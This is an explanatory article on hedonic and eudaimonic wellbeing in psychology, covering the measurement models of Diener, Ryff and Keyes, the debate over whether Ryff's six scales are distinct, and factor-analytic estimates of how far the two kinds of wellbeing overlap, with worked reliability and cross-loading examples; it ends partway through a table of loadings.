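# Hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing in psychological research

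## What do psychologists mean by hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing?

Hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing are the two broad conceptions of a good life that psychologists try to measure. Hedonic wellbeing means feeling good and being satisfied with one's life. Eudaimonic wellbeing, from the Greek word *eudaimonia*, means living or functioning well, through things such as purpose, growth, good relationships or virtue. Researchers disagree about which things belong on this list. Martela and Sheldon (2019) cite "feeling good" versus "doing well" as a common shorthand for the difference between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing.

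Two hypothetical people illustrate the contrast. A man has retired early on a comfortable income. He sleeps well, enjoys his meals, rarely worries and says he is satisfied with his life, but he has no aims and cannot name anything he has learned in years. A woman of the same age runs an understaffed hospice. She is tired most evenings and often sad, but she knows what her work is for, is getting better at it, and trusts her colleagues. The man would score much higher than the woman on a hedonic measure and much lower on a eudaimonic one. Researchers need data to establish how often real people differ in this way, and the answer depends partly on what they include in each measure.

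### Ancient sources

Both conceptions go back to Greek philosophers, whom Ryff, Boylan and Kirsch (2021) compare in *Eudaimonic and Hedonic Well-Being*. Aristippus (435–356 BCE) taught that the goal of life is the greatest possible pleasure and that happiness is the sum of one's pleasant moments. Epicurus (341–270 BCE) instead sought tranquillity, freedom from fear and pain, and a self-sufficient life among friends. Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, called the highest human good eudaimonia and defined it as activity of the soul in accord with virtue. According to *Eudaimonia in the contemporary science of subjective well-being*, translators have traditionally used "happiness" for this word, while many contemporary philosophers prefer "flourishing". "Flourishing" is less misleading because Aristotle was describing an activity rather than a mood.

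The deeper disagreement is about whether satisfying a desire is always good for a person. If wellbeing is pleasure or satisfaction, people who get what they want and enjoy it are doing well, whatever they wanted. Eudaimonic theorists deny this. Ryan and Deci (2001), in *On Happiness and Human Potentials*, quote the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who distinguished needs that people merely feel from needs rooted in human nature, and who thought that satisfying some felt needs harms a person's growth. Anyone who agrees with Fromm needs an account of human nature that distinguishes good desires from bad ones. Hedonists don't need one, which is a large part of why hedonism appeals to people who design surveys.

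### How the split entered psychology

Modern hedonic measures grew out of survey research and owe little to Aristippus. In the 1960s Norman Bradburn wanted to know how social changes, such as shifts in employment and education, affected ordinary people. He chose happiness as the outcome to track and scored it as the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings. Respondents' answers about pleasant feelings only weakly predicted their answers about unpleasant ones, so he treated the two as separate dimensions. Frank Andrews and Stephen Withey later added a third component, people's judgements of how satisfied they were with their lives.

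Ed Diener's *Subjective Well-Being* (1984, reprinted 2009) brought this work together and identified three kinds of definition. The first defines wellbeing by an external standard such as virtue. Diener placed Aristotle here and left such definitions out of his own model because they rest on the observer's values. The second relies on people's judgments of their own lives by their own standards, and the third on whether their pleasant feelings outweigh their unpleasant ones. Subjective wellbeing (SWB) combines the second and third. In Diener's model, health, comfort, virtue and wealth may influence SWB but are not part of it. "Subjective" here means that wellbeing is measured from the point of view of the person whose life it is, a definition that Replication Index's *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* (2025) takes from the philosopher Alex Michalos.

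Five years later, in *Happiness Is Everything, or Is It?*, Carol Ryff (1989) objected that the field had never worked out what it was measuring. She pointed out that Bradburn had been studying social change, and that gerontologists had built a leading life satisfaction index to identify people who were ageing successfully. Neither project had set out to define wellbeing, yet both produced instruments that became standard. Bradburn had also translated Aristotle's term eudaimonia as happiness, which Ryff, following the psychologist Alan Waterman, considered a mistake that had affected the field for twenty years. These accidental origins don't make the questionnaires bad, but they do weaken the claim that SWB's three components are *the* structure of wellbeing, because a statistical analysis can only find structure among the questions researchers thought to ask.

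Ryff based her alternative on theories that survey researchers had mostly ignored: Abraham Maslow on self-actualization, Carl Rogers on the fully functioning person, Erik Erikson on the stages of adult life, and Marie Jahoda on positive mental health. She looked for the points on which they agreed and wrote scales to measure them. When 321 adults completed the new scales and six established measures, four of Ryff's dimensions (positive relations, autonomy, purpose and growth) did not correlate strongly with the older measures. Her respondents were unusually healthy and well educated, so the exact figures may not apply to other groups.

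In 1993, Waterman compared "personal expressiveness", the sense of being intensely alive and authentic in an activity, with plain enjoyment. As Ryan and Deci describe his results, the two correlated strongly, but expressiveness was more closely associated with challenge and effort, and enjoyment with being relaxed and away from problems. Ryan and Deci's own review organized the field's scattered disputes into a hedonic and a eudaimonic tradition, which they called distinct but overlapping. They also noted that the split involves two separate questions, what wellbeing is and what produces it. A researcher can consistently accept SWB as the measure of wellbeing and still believe that growth and purpose raise it more than the pursuit of pleasure does.

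*From happiness to meaning* (Akhter, Kumar and Shaheen, 2026), a systematic review of 71 primary studies and 15 meta-analyses, still organizes the literature around the distinction between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing, and reports that researchers still debate whether the two can be separated at all.

### Three models and their questionnaires

Subjective wellbeing consists of life satisfaction, frequent positive affect and infrequent negative affect. Psychologists use "affect" to mean feeling and mood. Researchers usually measure positive and negative affect by how often people experience them. A typical item, from the collection that Ryff and colleagues print, is "During the past 30 days, how much of the time did you feel cheerful?"

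Ryff's model of psychological wellbeing (PWB) has six dimensions. Autonomy is judging and guiding oneself by one's own standards, environmental mastery is managing the demands of daily life, and personal growth is continuing to develop. Positive relations are warm and trusting ties, purpose in life is having aims and a sense of direction, and self-acceptance is a positive attitude to oneself, faults included. One of the items for purpose is "I have a sense of direction and purpose in life." Ryff thought personal growth came closest to what Aristotle meant by eudaimonia.

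Both models leave out society at large. In 1998, the sociologist Corey Keyes addressed this with a model of social wellbeing that has five components. Gallagher, Lopez and Preacher (2009) describe Ryff's model as private, because its dimensions concern the challenges of a person's own life, and Keyes's as public, because its dimensions concern the tasks people face as members of a society.

- Social integration: feeling that one belongs to a community.
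- Social contribution: believing that one has something of value to give.
- Social coherence: finding the social world intelligible.
- Social acceptance: holding a favourable view of other people.
- Social actualization: believing that society is realising its potential.

Keyes surveyed 373 adults in Dane County, Wisconsin, by telephone using his acceptance items. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* lists the items, which include "People are kind" and the reverse-scored "Other people are unreliable". These are odd items for a wellbeing scale because they measure how respondents judge other people, so a respondent who lives among unreliable people will score low for answering accurately.

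### Where life satisfaction belongs

Most researchers classify life satisfaction as hedonic wellbeing, partly because it was included in Diener's model of subjective wellbeing (SWB), which became the usual measure of hedonic wellbeing. The classification can also be defended because hedonic psychologists, as Ryan and Deci describe them, count as pleasure not only bodily pleasure but also the satisfaction of reaching a goal and, more broadly, any judgement about the good and bad elements of life. The sociologist Veenhoven goes further and equates life satisfaction with hedonic happiness, because he defines happiness as the subjective enjoyment of one's life as a whole.

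The critics' strongest argument rests on the wording of the questions. The most widely used instrument is the five-item Satisfaction With Life Scale. One of its items, reproduced in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*, is "In most ways, my life is close to my ideal". The item doesn't mention feelings, so the hospice director could agree with it on a miserable evening if her ideal is a useful life. Replication Index therefore separates affect, which is hedonic, from life satisfaction, which is evaluative and rests on a different conception of wellbeing. Ryan and Deci themselves changed their definitions. Their later introduction, *Hedonia, eudaimonia, and well-being* (2008), defined the hedonic tradition by positive and negative affect alone and described the eudaimonic one as concerned with living "in a full and deeply satisfying way".

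Díaz, Stavraki and colleagues (2015), in *The eudaimonic component of satisfaction with life and psychological well-being*, gave the Satisfaction With Life Scale and Ryff's scales to 400 adults in Colombia and 401 in Spain. They concluded that life satisfaction belongs with Ryff's dimensions. Judging that conclusion requires a few statistical ideas that most of the evidence about hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing also depends on.

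### Reliability, factors and loadings

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences between people. The rest is random error, such as a misread question or a careless tick. One way to estimate reliability is to give the same people the same scale twice and correlate the results. Another is coefficient alpha, which is higher when answers to a scale's items agree with one another and when the scale is longer. *The Satisfaction with Life Scale* (Diener, Emmons and colleagues, 1985) reports a two-month retest correlation of 0.82 and an alpha of 0.87 for the scale. Single questions are less reliable. Diener's review cites a one-item rating, from "delighted" to "terrible", on which people's answers correlated at only about 0.66 over 15 minutes. People's lives rarely change in 15 minutes, so nearly all of the gap between 0.66 and a perfect correlation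 must be random error. Over six months the correlation was 0.40, but random error and real change are hard to tell apart over that period.

A *factor*, or latent factor, is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from the correlations among answers. If people who endorse one satisfaction item tend to endorse the other four, a single underlying variable could explain the pattern. A *loading* is the strength of the link between an indicator (an item or a whole scale) and a factor. In a one-factor model, the predicted correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings.

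For example, in the Colombian data, Díaz and colleagues extracted one factor, on which life satisfaction loaded at 0.47 and personal growth at 0.45. The predicted correlation between the two is 0.47 × 0.45, or 0.21, which matches the observed correlation. Self-acceptance loaded at 0.81, so its predicted correlation with life satisfaction is 0.38, but the observed correlation was 0.55. The two scales therefore share something beyond the common factor, which may be similar item content. One of Ryff's self-acceptance items has people look at the story of their life and say whether they are "pleased with how things have turned out", which could equally be an item in a life satisfaction questionnaire.

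*Confirmatory factor analysis* (CFA) tests a model that the researcher specifies in advance. The researcher decides which indicators load on which factor, usually one factor per indicator, and sets every other loading to zero. Software estimates the remaining loadings and the correlations between factors, calculates the correlations among indicators that the model implies, and measures how far these are from the observed ones. Ryff and Keyes (1995), in *The Structure of Psychological Well-Being Revisited*, used CFA to compare a six-factor model with a one-factor model. Good fit is limited evidence for a model, since a rival model may fit the same data about as well.

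That is roughly what happened in the Spanish sample. A single factor for life satisfaction and Ryff's scales fitted well, and so did two correlated factors. Díaz and colleagues preferred the single factor because its chi-square, a measure of mismatch, was lower (88.85 against 99.09). But a one-factor model is ordinarily just a two-factor model with the correlation between the factors fixed at 1, and freeing that correlation cannot make the mismatch worse. Either the two models differed in some other way or the figures contain an error. A bigger problem is that the participants answered no questions about positive or negative affect, so the study cannot show whether life satisfaction is closer to Ryff's dimensions than to pleasant feeling. The wording of its items is a stronger reason to call life satisfaction partly eudaimonic. Including life satisfaction in a "hedonic" score will probably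 bring the two kinds of wellbeing closer together, so it is worth checking whether a study does this.

### Correcting for measurement error

Random error makes two scales look less related than the things they measure. It widens the spread of scores on each scale but adds nothing to the way the scales vary together, and a correlation is the shared variation relative to the spread. To undo the effect, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

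corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If a hedonic scale with a reliability of 0.80 and a eudaimonic scale with a reliability of 0.75 correlate at 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.75) = 0.60 / 0.775, or about 0.77. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two variables share, so the correction raises the overlap from 36% to 60%. CFA produces a comparable figure without a separate correction, because the *latent correlation* it estimates between two factors already has random error removed. Díaz and colleagues' estimate for life satisfaction and psychological wellbeing in Spain is also 0.77. Both sides of the argument can cite a correlation of this size, since it is too high for the two kinds of wellbeing to be unrelated but too low for them to be identical.

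The formula corrects only for random error. A good mood on the day, or a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items, can raise a person's scores on both scales, and the correction magnifies the resulting overlap as if it were real. Ryff's scales offer no protection against the effect of mood, but they offer some against habitual agreement, because half of the items drafted for each scale described a low scorer.

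### Differences between people and changes within a person

All the correlations above compare people with one another, showing whether those with more purpose are also happier. Ryan and Deci treat why the same person is better off today than yesterday as a "largely independent question." The relationship between purpose and happiness within a person can even be the opposite of the one between people. Suppose Anna usually rates her sense of purpose at 8 out of 10 and her cheerfulness at 7, while Ben rates both at 4. Anna has more purpose than Ben and is also more cheerful. But on days when either of them takes on something hard and worthwhile, their purpose rises by a point and their cheerfulness drops by one, so each is less cheerful on days with more purpose. A one-time survey of Anna and Ben would show only the first pattern, and correcting for measurement error would not reveal the second.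 To find it, researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly, and even then they need an experiment, or something close to one, to learn whether the extra purpose caused the drop in cheerfulness.

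## Do Ryff's scales measure six different things?

Ryff's questionnaire gives each person six scores. Researchers often report them separately, finding, for example, that purpose predicts one outcome and personal growth another. Such findings are informative only if the six scores measure different things. In 2006, two groups of researchers argued in print about whether they do. The answer depends partly on how many items a study uses and whether people answer on paper or to an interviewer.

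### From theories to questions

Besides Maslow, Rogers, Erikson and Jahoda, Ryff drew on Carl Jung's account of individuation, Gordon Allport's of maturity, and work on the adult life course by Charlotte Bühler and Bernice Neugarten. She thought researchers had neglected these theories because few came with usable measures, because together they listed too many criteria, and because critics found them value-laden. Autonomy is an example of the agreement she found among them. Maslow's self-actualizers resist the pressure of their culture, Rogers's fully functioning people don't look to others for approval, and Jung's individuated people no longer cling to the beliefs of the crowd. (Critics have since asked whether this is a specifically Western ideal.)

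Agreement among theorists is a reasonable basis for choosing what to measure, but it can't show that the chosen features are separate. A theorist who says that healthy people accept themselves and also manage their lives well may be describing one feature in two ways.

Ryff described a high scorer and a low scorer for each dimension. The intended differences between the dimensions are easier to see in the descriptions of low scorers.

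| Dimension | A low scorer | An item from the 18-item version, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Conforms to social pressure and leans on others for important decisions | I trust my own opinions even when most people think otherwise |
| Environmental mastery | Struggles with everyday affairs and feels unable to change them | I handle my daily responsibilities well |
| Personal growth | Feels stagnant and bored with life | My life has been a constant process of learning and change |
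| Positive relations | Has few close, trusting ties and finds it hard to be warm | Others would call me generous with my time |
| Purpose in life | Has few aims and no sense of direction | Some people drift through life, but I don't |
| Self-acceptance | Is disappointed with the past and wishes to be different | I like most parts of my personality |

Three writers then drafted about 80 items per dimension, half of them for each portrait. Ryff cut each set to 32, gave the items to her 321 adults, and correlated every item with every scale. She dropped items that correlated weakly with their own scale or more strongly with another, until 20 per scale remained. The finished scales were reliable, with alphas from 0.86 to 0.93 and six-week retest correlations from 0.81 to 0.88.

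Some of the scales also overlapped heavily. Self-acceptance correlated at 0.76 with environmental mastery (about 0.83 after correction for measurement error) and at 0.72 with purpose. Ryff acknowledged that such scales might be measuring the same thing. To defend treating them as separate, she cited how she had selected the items and differences in how the scales related to age and to older measures. For instance, self-acceptance and mastery grouped with life satisfaction and mood, while purpose did not. But she used the same 321 people to select the items and to test the scales. Some of the items that separated the scales in that sample must have done so by chance, so the scales would probably overlap more in a new sample.

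### What the shorter versions lose

The full questionnaire has 120 items, too many for most surveys, so researchers have also used shorter versions with 14, nine, seven or three items per scale. The two most common are the 42-item version, with seven items per scale, and the 18-item version, with three. SPARQtools' *Psychological Wellbeing Scale* gives completion times of six to eight minutes for the 42-item version and three to five minutes for the 18-item version.

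Shortening the scales saves a few minutes but makes them much less reliable. A 20-item scale with an alpha of 0.90 has an average correlation between items of about 0.31. With the same average correlation, alpha falls to about 0.76 for seven items and about 0.57 for three. Dirk van Dierendonck found a similar pattern when he tested three lengths of Ryff's scales on two Dutch samples in 2004. *Best news yet on the six-factor model of well-being* (Ryff and Singer, 2006) reports his alphas as 0.77 to 0.90 with 14 items, 0.61 to 0.83 with nine, and 0.17 to 0.77 with three.

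The three-item scales do worst partly by design. When Ryff and Keyes shortened the questionnaire, they chose three items per scale to cover as much of each concept as possible, and items about different parts of a concept correlate less with one another. The purpose scale is affected most. Its items are about living one day at a time, not drifting through life, and feeling that one has already done all there is to do. A contented 80-year-old could reasonably agree with all three, but agreeing with the first and third lowers the score. Tibubos and Reinwarth (2025) gave the German translation to 3,374 adults aged 45 to 85 and found an alpha of 0.17 for purpose and 0.35 for autonomy. Self-acceptance had the highest alpha of the six, at 0.66.

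Unreliable scales also look more distinct than they are. In the German data, self-acceptance and mastery correlated at 0.53. Correcting for their alphas raises this to about 0.84, almost the same as the corrected correlation from Ryff's long scales. Low correlations among three-item scales are therefore weak evidence for six dimensions.

### One overlapping pair, or four overlapping scales?

Latent correlations largely avoid this problem. Ryff and Keyes estimated them from telephone interviews with 1,108 American adults, a pretest for the long-running national study Midlife in the United States (MIDUS). Their best model had six factors plus a "second-order" factor, a broader variable that accounts for the correlations among the six. Self-acceptance and mastery correlated at 0.85, and the other fourteen correlations lay between 0.24 and 0.65. This suggested that the scales were distinct, with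 the possible exception of self-acceptance and mastery.

Springer and Hauser (2006) got a different result in *An assessment of the construct validity of Ryff's Scales of Psychological Well-Being*, where they analysed answers that people had written themselves. The answers came from three large surveys: the main MIDUS survey (2,731 people), the National Survey of Families and Households (9,240), and the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study (6,282), which follows people who graduated from Wisconsin high schools in 1957. In all three surveys, mastery, growth, purpose and self-acceptance were hard to tell apart.

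| Survey | How people answered | Items | Latent correlations among the four scales | After adjustment for wording and order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDUS pretest (Ryff and Keyes) | Telephone | 18 | 0.38–0.85 | – |
| Wisconsin | Telephone | 12 | 0.61–1.03 | – |
| Wisconsin | Mail | 42 | 0.91–0.98 | 0.90–0.97 |
| Families and Households | On paper, at home | 18 | 0.76–0.98 | 0.90–0.99 |
| MIDUS | Mail | 18 | 0.75–0.87 | 0.89–0.96 |

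Springer and Hauser then tested whether features of the questionnaire had produced the overlap. Agreeing with "The demands of everyday life often get me down", for example, lowers a person's mastery score, and people may answer such reverse-scored items differently whatever the topic. Springer and Hauser therefore added a factor on which every reverse-scored item could load alongside its own dimension. They also let the errors of neighbouring items correlate, in case one answer influenced the next, and for the Wisconsin data they did the same for three pairs of items with nearly identical content. These changes greatly improved the model's fit, but they hardly altered the correlations between dimensions in the Wisconsin data and raised them in the other two surveys.

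The rise probably occurs because a three-item scale cannot contain equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-scored items. In the 18-item version, the purpose and positive relations scales have two reverse-scored items each, and the other four have one each. Someone who tends to agree with everything will therefore score too low on the purpose scale and too high on the self-acceptance scale, which makes the two look more different than they are. Controlling for scoring direction removes this artificial difference.

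Survey mode made a larger difference. The MIDUS pretest and main survey used the same 18 items, but the correlation between purpose and mastery was 0.38 in the pretest, conducted by telephone, and 0.76 in the main survey, conducted by mail. The two teams used different statistical methods, but when Springer and Hauser applied theirs to the pretest data, they got results similar to the original ones, with somewhat larger correlations.

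They trusted the written answers more, because people describe themselves less favourably on paper than to an interviewer and so are presumably more candid. This argument is plausible but indirect. Candour should lower average scores, but it is less clear that it should make the correlations between scales more accurate. Mastery and self-acceptance, however, overlap almost completely whichever way people answer. In the Wisconsin telephone data, their estimated correlation was 1.03, which was not significantly different from 1, the maximum possible for a true correlation.

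### Ryff and Singer's reply

Ryff and Singer answered that the analyses supported Ryff's model. Springer and Hauser had fitted ten models to the Wisconsin mail data, including some that merged three or four of the scales, and the best of the ten still had six factors. Ryff and Singer also complained that their critics had proposed no alternative.

They rejected the adjustments too. Personality researchers include reverse-scored items on purpose, to counter habitual agreement, so they thought it perverse to treat these items as a source of error. They also noticed that Springer and Hauser had confused scoring with wording. Only nine of the 22 items that Springer and Hauser called negatively worded contained a negative. For example, "It seems to me that most other people have more friends than I do" is an affirmative sentence, but agreeing with it lowers the respondent's score.

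Ryff and Singer's longest argument was that scales can be highly correlated with each other and still relate differently to other variables. In a study of 135 older women, those with more environmental mastery slept longer, but self-acceptance was not linked to sleep length. Other research linked divorce and separation to lower self-acceptance in both sexes. Ryff and Singer reviewed many such studies and repeatedly observed that no two or three scales had the same pattern of results.

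They also argued from clinical practice. In Giovanni Fava's "well-being therapy" for people recovering from recurrent depression, patients record good experiences and the therapist relates them to Ryff's dimensions. Over six years, 40% of the treated patients relapsed, compared with 90% of those who received ordinary clinical management. This supports the usefulness of discussing six concepts, such as purpose and self-acceptance, separately in therapy, but it leaves open whether a questionnaire can give six distinct scores.

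### Why six factors can fit best and still be nearly redundant

Comparing the fit of one-factor and two-factor models tests whether the correlation between the two factors is *exactly* 1. In a large sample, the test will almost always reject a correlation of 1, however close to 1 the true value is. Suppose two scales each have a reliability of 0.77, about the average for the seven-item scales. Their observed correlation should be 0.77 if they measure the same thing, and about 0.75 if the latent correlation is 0.97. With 300 people, the sampling error is about 0.024, so a gap of 0.02 would go unnoticed. With 6,282 people, the error is about 0.005, and the gap is more than four times that. Two factors will therefore fit better in the larger survey, even though they share 94% of their variation.

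This is the main point of *Bad News Indeed for Ryff's Six-Factor Model of Well-Being*, Springer, Hauser and Freese's rejoinder to Ryff and Singer. They added that a model merging the four overlapping scales still fit the data from the Wisconsin study and the Families and Households survey very well, by an index less sensitive to sample size. In MIDUS, a model that merged purpose with growth did better than the six-factor model on a criterion that rewards simplicity.

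Their most persuasive evidence came from sorting the 28 Wisconsin items for mastery, growth, purpose and self-acceptance into four new scales. They ignored what the items were about and grouped them by position in the questionnaire and direction of scoring, so that one scale held mostly early, ordinarily scored items, another held late, reverse-scored ones, and so on. The new scales were as reliable as Ryff's (average alpha 0.771 against 0.767) and about as strongly correlated with one another (0.616 against 0.611). A factor model built on the new grouping even fitted better than one built on Ryff's, and the same happened in the other two surveys. Good relative fit is therefore not enough to validate Ryff's four dimensions, because a grouping that ignores content can achieve it too.

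The rejoinder also undermines most of the evidence that the scales have different correlates. In a sample of 135, a correlation must reach about 0.17 to be statistically significant. If sleep correlates at 0.18 with mastery and 0.15 with self-acceptance, only the correlation with mastery will be significant, though the two are practically the same. Springer and colleagues simulated studies in which four scales measured the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.50. With 1,250 people, six comparisons and true correlations of 0.10, at least 79% of the simulated studies produced the kind of differences that Ryff and Singer had cited. Researchers need to test whether two correlations differ, and none of the evidence in the reply included such a test.

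The strongest evidence for Ryff's side comes from age differences. If all the scales measured one trait, scores on them should change in the same direction with age, and Springer and colleagues accept that opposite changes would at first sight count against a single trait. In Ryff's early studies, mastery rose with age and purpose fell. Springer and colleagues dismissed such differences as tiny because age group accounted for at most 2% of the variation in any scale in MIDUS. In the later German data, however, age accounted for about 6% of the variation in purpose. Average purpose fell from 3.75 among people aged 45 to 54 to 3.12 among those over 75, while mastery rose slightly, from 3.73 to 3.85.

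So the purpose items do measure something that the mastery items miss, but it may not be purpose. Two of the three items are about thinking of the future and having things left to do, and old people have fewer years ahead of them. The decline in scores may reflect this more than any loss of direction.

### Later models and the effect of wording

Confirmatory factor analysis could have exaggerated the overlap because it usually ties each item to a single factor. If a growth item also depends on purpose, the model can account for this only by raising the correlation between the growth and purpose factors. Exploratory structural equation modeling (ESEM) lets every item load on every factor, so it can represent the growth item's link to purpose as a cross-loading.

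*Evaluating the Construct Validity of Ryff's Scales of Psychological Well-Being* (Hsu, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) applied exploratory structural equation modeling (ESEM) to the 18 items in the MIDUS survey. The best model had six factors plus one for reverse-scored items. Correlations among the six ranged from −0.09 to 0.61, whereas Springer and Hauser's adjusted correlations for the same survey were all above 0.76. The lower correlations appear to support treating the six dimensions as distinct.

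The loadings are evidence against that reading. Five of the 18 items loaded weakly on their own factor and more strongly, or nearly as strongly, on another. The growth item about having given up on big improvements loaded at 0.21 on growth and 0.70 on purpose. The purpose item about not drifting through life loaded at 0.06 on purpose and 0.45 on self-acceptance. The five items with the largest loadings on the "purpose" factor are all reverse-scored, and they come from three different scales. The factor seems to reflect scoring direction at least as much as purpose, despite the separate factor meant to absorb that effect. Its low correlations with the other factors are therefore weak evidence about purpose as Ryff defined it. Researchers who add up the three purpose items in the usual way aren't measuring this factor.

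The German study allows a direct comparison of the effects of phrasing and content. Tibubos and Reinwarth used an index of fit on which 0.90 is acceptable and 0.95 very good. A model with a single wellbeing factor scored 0.65. Splitting that factor into Ryff's six raised the score to 0.78. Keeping the single factor and adding factors for positively and negatively phrased items raised it to 0.90, with a similar increase in complexity. They call this a bifactor model, although its narrower factors represent phrasing rather than kinds of wellbeing. A model with both Ryff's six factors and the phrasing factors scored 0.96. Ryff's distinctions therefore still improve the fit once phrasing is in the model, but phrasing explains more of the pattern of answers.

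### Which scores to interpret

The 18-item version supports a total score, which had an alpha of 0.75 in Germany. Its separate scales are too unreliable to describe an individual. Comparing them, especially purpose, is risky even in large surveys because differences between scales may come from the number of reverse-scored items.

In the 42-item version, the case for interpreting a scale separately is strongest for autonomy. Its latent correlations with the other five scales in the Wisconsin mail data were 0.74 to 0.83, high but clearly below 1. Springer and colleagues would also keep positive relations separate and combine the remaining four scales into one index. The case for separating positive relations is weaker than they imply, since that scale correlated with those four at 0.87 to 0.92 in the same data.

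With 14 or 20 items each, all six scales are reliable enough to score separately, but reliable scales can still overlap. Van Dierendonck's Dutch respondents also filled in the questionnaire themselves, and their answers showed correlations approaching 0.90 among the same four scales (purpose, self-acceptance, mastery and growth). Because a result found with the purpose scale could equally reflect any of the other three, a researcher who wants to attribute it to purpose should test whether purpose predicts the outcome better than they do, then repeat the test in a second sample.

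## Do the two separate in questionnaire data?

Four of Ryff's six scales overlap so heavily that they may all measure the same thing, but it could still differ from feeling good and being satisfied with life. To test this, researchers give the same people hedonic and eudaimonic scales and estimate the latent correlation between the two sets. Their estimates range from 0.60 to 0.97, so the two share between 36% and 94% of their variation. Estimates from a single dataset range from 0.60 to 0.82, so some of the disagreement comes from differences in statistical method.

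### Estimates from confirmatory factor analysis

In 2009, Gallagher and colleagues tested whether the combined 14 components of Diener's, Ryff's and Keyes's models fall under one, two or three broader factors. One sample was 591 students at a university in the American Midwest, who answered 100 items online. The other was about 4,000 adults in the second wave of MIDUS, who answered the 42-item version of Ryff's scales, 15 items on social wellbeing and 17 on feelings and satisfaction.

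A model with three broader factors (hedonic, eudaimonic and social) fitted best in both samples, but only by a small margin. On an index where 0.95 counts as very good, the one-factor model scored 0.957 in the MIDUS data and the three-factor model 0.963. The latent correlation between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing was 0.92 among the students and 0.78 among the adults, not far from the 0.84 that Keyes, Shmotkin and Ryff reported in 2002.

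The students' higher figure is probably partly due to the choice of mood scale. Their positive affect scale contains words such as "determined", "inspired" and "strong", which describe engagement at least as much as pleasure. The MIDUS scale includes "cheerful" and "calm and peaceful". Among the students, positive affect correlated at 0.55 with purpose and only −0.31 with negative affect. *Revisiting the Empirical Distinction Between Hedonic and Eudaimonic Aspects of Well-Being* (Joshanloo, 2015) reports corresponding correlations of 0.44 and −0.60 in the MIDUS data. The students' "hedonic" factor therefore partly measured engagement, which helps explain why it was hard to distinguish from eudaimonic wellbeing.

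A team led by David Disabato obtained an even higher estimate in 2016. The latent correlation was 0.96 among 7,617 people in an international survey, according to *Support for a general factor of well-being* (Longo, Coyne and colleagues, 2016). Two variables this closely related can still differ by up to 0.28 in how strongly they correlate with a third. When Disabato's team compared the two factors' correlations with other measures, they differed by 0.07 on average, according to Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2025) in *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)*. For example, if hedonic wellbeing correlated with some measure at 0.50, a difference of that size would mean a correlation of 0.43 or 0.57 for eudaimonic wellbeing. A few of the differences may be larger than the average, but researchers have little reason to expect different results from the two scores.

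### The effect of answer formats

People's answers depend partly on the format of the answer scale, which often differs between hedonic and eudaimonic items. Felicia Huppert and Timothy So chose ten wellbeing items from the European Social Survey and found two factors, which looked like positive feeling and positive functioning. Longo and colleagues noticed that the two groups of items were also scored in opposite directions. On the items about happiness, calm, energy and resilience, a higher number meant higher wellbeing. On the other six, which included meaning, competence and engagement, 1 meant "agree strongly", so a higher number meant lower wellbeing. In earlier simulations, a change of direction like this produced a spurious second factor even when only 10% of respondents failed to notice it.

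Longo and colleagues reanalysed the survey answers of 41,461 Europeans and found a correlation of 0.76 between the two factors. They then gave nearly the same items to 507 Americans, using one rating scale from "not at all" to "extremely" for every item, and the correlation rose to 0.97.

That is strong evidence that the original two factors partly reflected the format, but 0.97 may be too high because some people choose the upper end of any scale. Using a single scale for all ten items makes this habit look like agreement between feeling and functioning. The second sample also differed from the first in country and recruitment method, so we can't attribute the whole rise from 0.76 to 0.97 to the format.

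The same concern applies to MIDUS. Its respondents reported how much of the time they felt each emotion, rated their satisfaction from 0 to 10, and answered Ryff's and Keyes's items on a seven-point scale of agreement. These different formats may have made the hedonic and eudaimonic factors slightly more distinct. But they can't be the main reason the factors separated more clearly among the adults than among the students, because the students' scales also had several formats.

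### How an ignored cross-loading inflates a correlation

Joshanloo argued that the high correlations were partly a product of CFA. CFA normally leaves out cross-loadings, so if self-acceptance depends on hedonic as well as eudaimonic wellbeing, the estimated correlation between the two factors will be too high.

A small invented example shows how large the effect can be. Call the hedonic factor H and the eudaimonic factor E, and let their true correlation be 0.5. Two hedonic indicators, say cheerfulness and calm, each load at 0.8 on H. Purpose loads at 0.7 on E. Self-acceptance loads at 0.5 on E and also at 0.4 on H. These values imply the following correlations:

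- Cheerfulness and calm: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- Purpose and self-acceptance: 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.49
- Either hedonic indicator and purpose: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28
- Either hedonic indicator and self-acceptance: 0.8 × (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.52

The average correlation between a hedonic and a eudaimonic indicator is therefore 0.40. A researcher who assumes that there are no cross-loadings will take 0.64 and 0.49 as measures of how well each pair reflects its own factor, and will correct for them as if for unreliability:

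estimated factor correlation = 0.40 / √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.40 / 0.56, or about 0.71

The true value was 0.5. If self-acceptance had loaded at 0.7 on E and not at all on H, the average would have been 0.28 and the same formula would have given exactly 0.5. This calculation is simplified. A CFA estimates all the loadings together and might give a somewhat different number, but the error is in the same direction.

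Joshanloo tested the idea on 3,986 people from the same MIDUS data that Gallagher and colleagues had analysed. He fitted three factors to the 14 scale scores, first by CFA and then by ESEM, which lets every scale load on every factor. The mean correlation among the factors fell from 0.71 with CFA to 0.47 with ESEM. The correlation between hedonic and psychological wellbeing fell from 0.82 to 0.60, between psychological and social wellbeing from 0.74 to 0.45, and between hedonic and social wellbeing from 0.58 to 0.36. The ESEM model also fitted better (0.941 against 0.896 on the index mentioned above). He concluded that the factors are related but distinct. Later studies, several by Joshanloo and colleagues, found a similar structure in five countries.

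### Are they still the same factors?

Disabato and colleagues object that the ESEM factors no longer match the concepts they are named after. Joshanloo's loadings largely bear this out.

| Scale | Hedonic factor | Psychological factor | Social factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affect | 0.78 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Negative affect | −0.69 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Environmental mastery | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
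| Self-acceptance | 0.48 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
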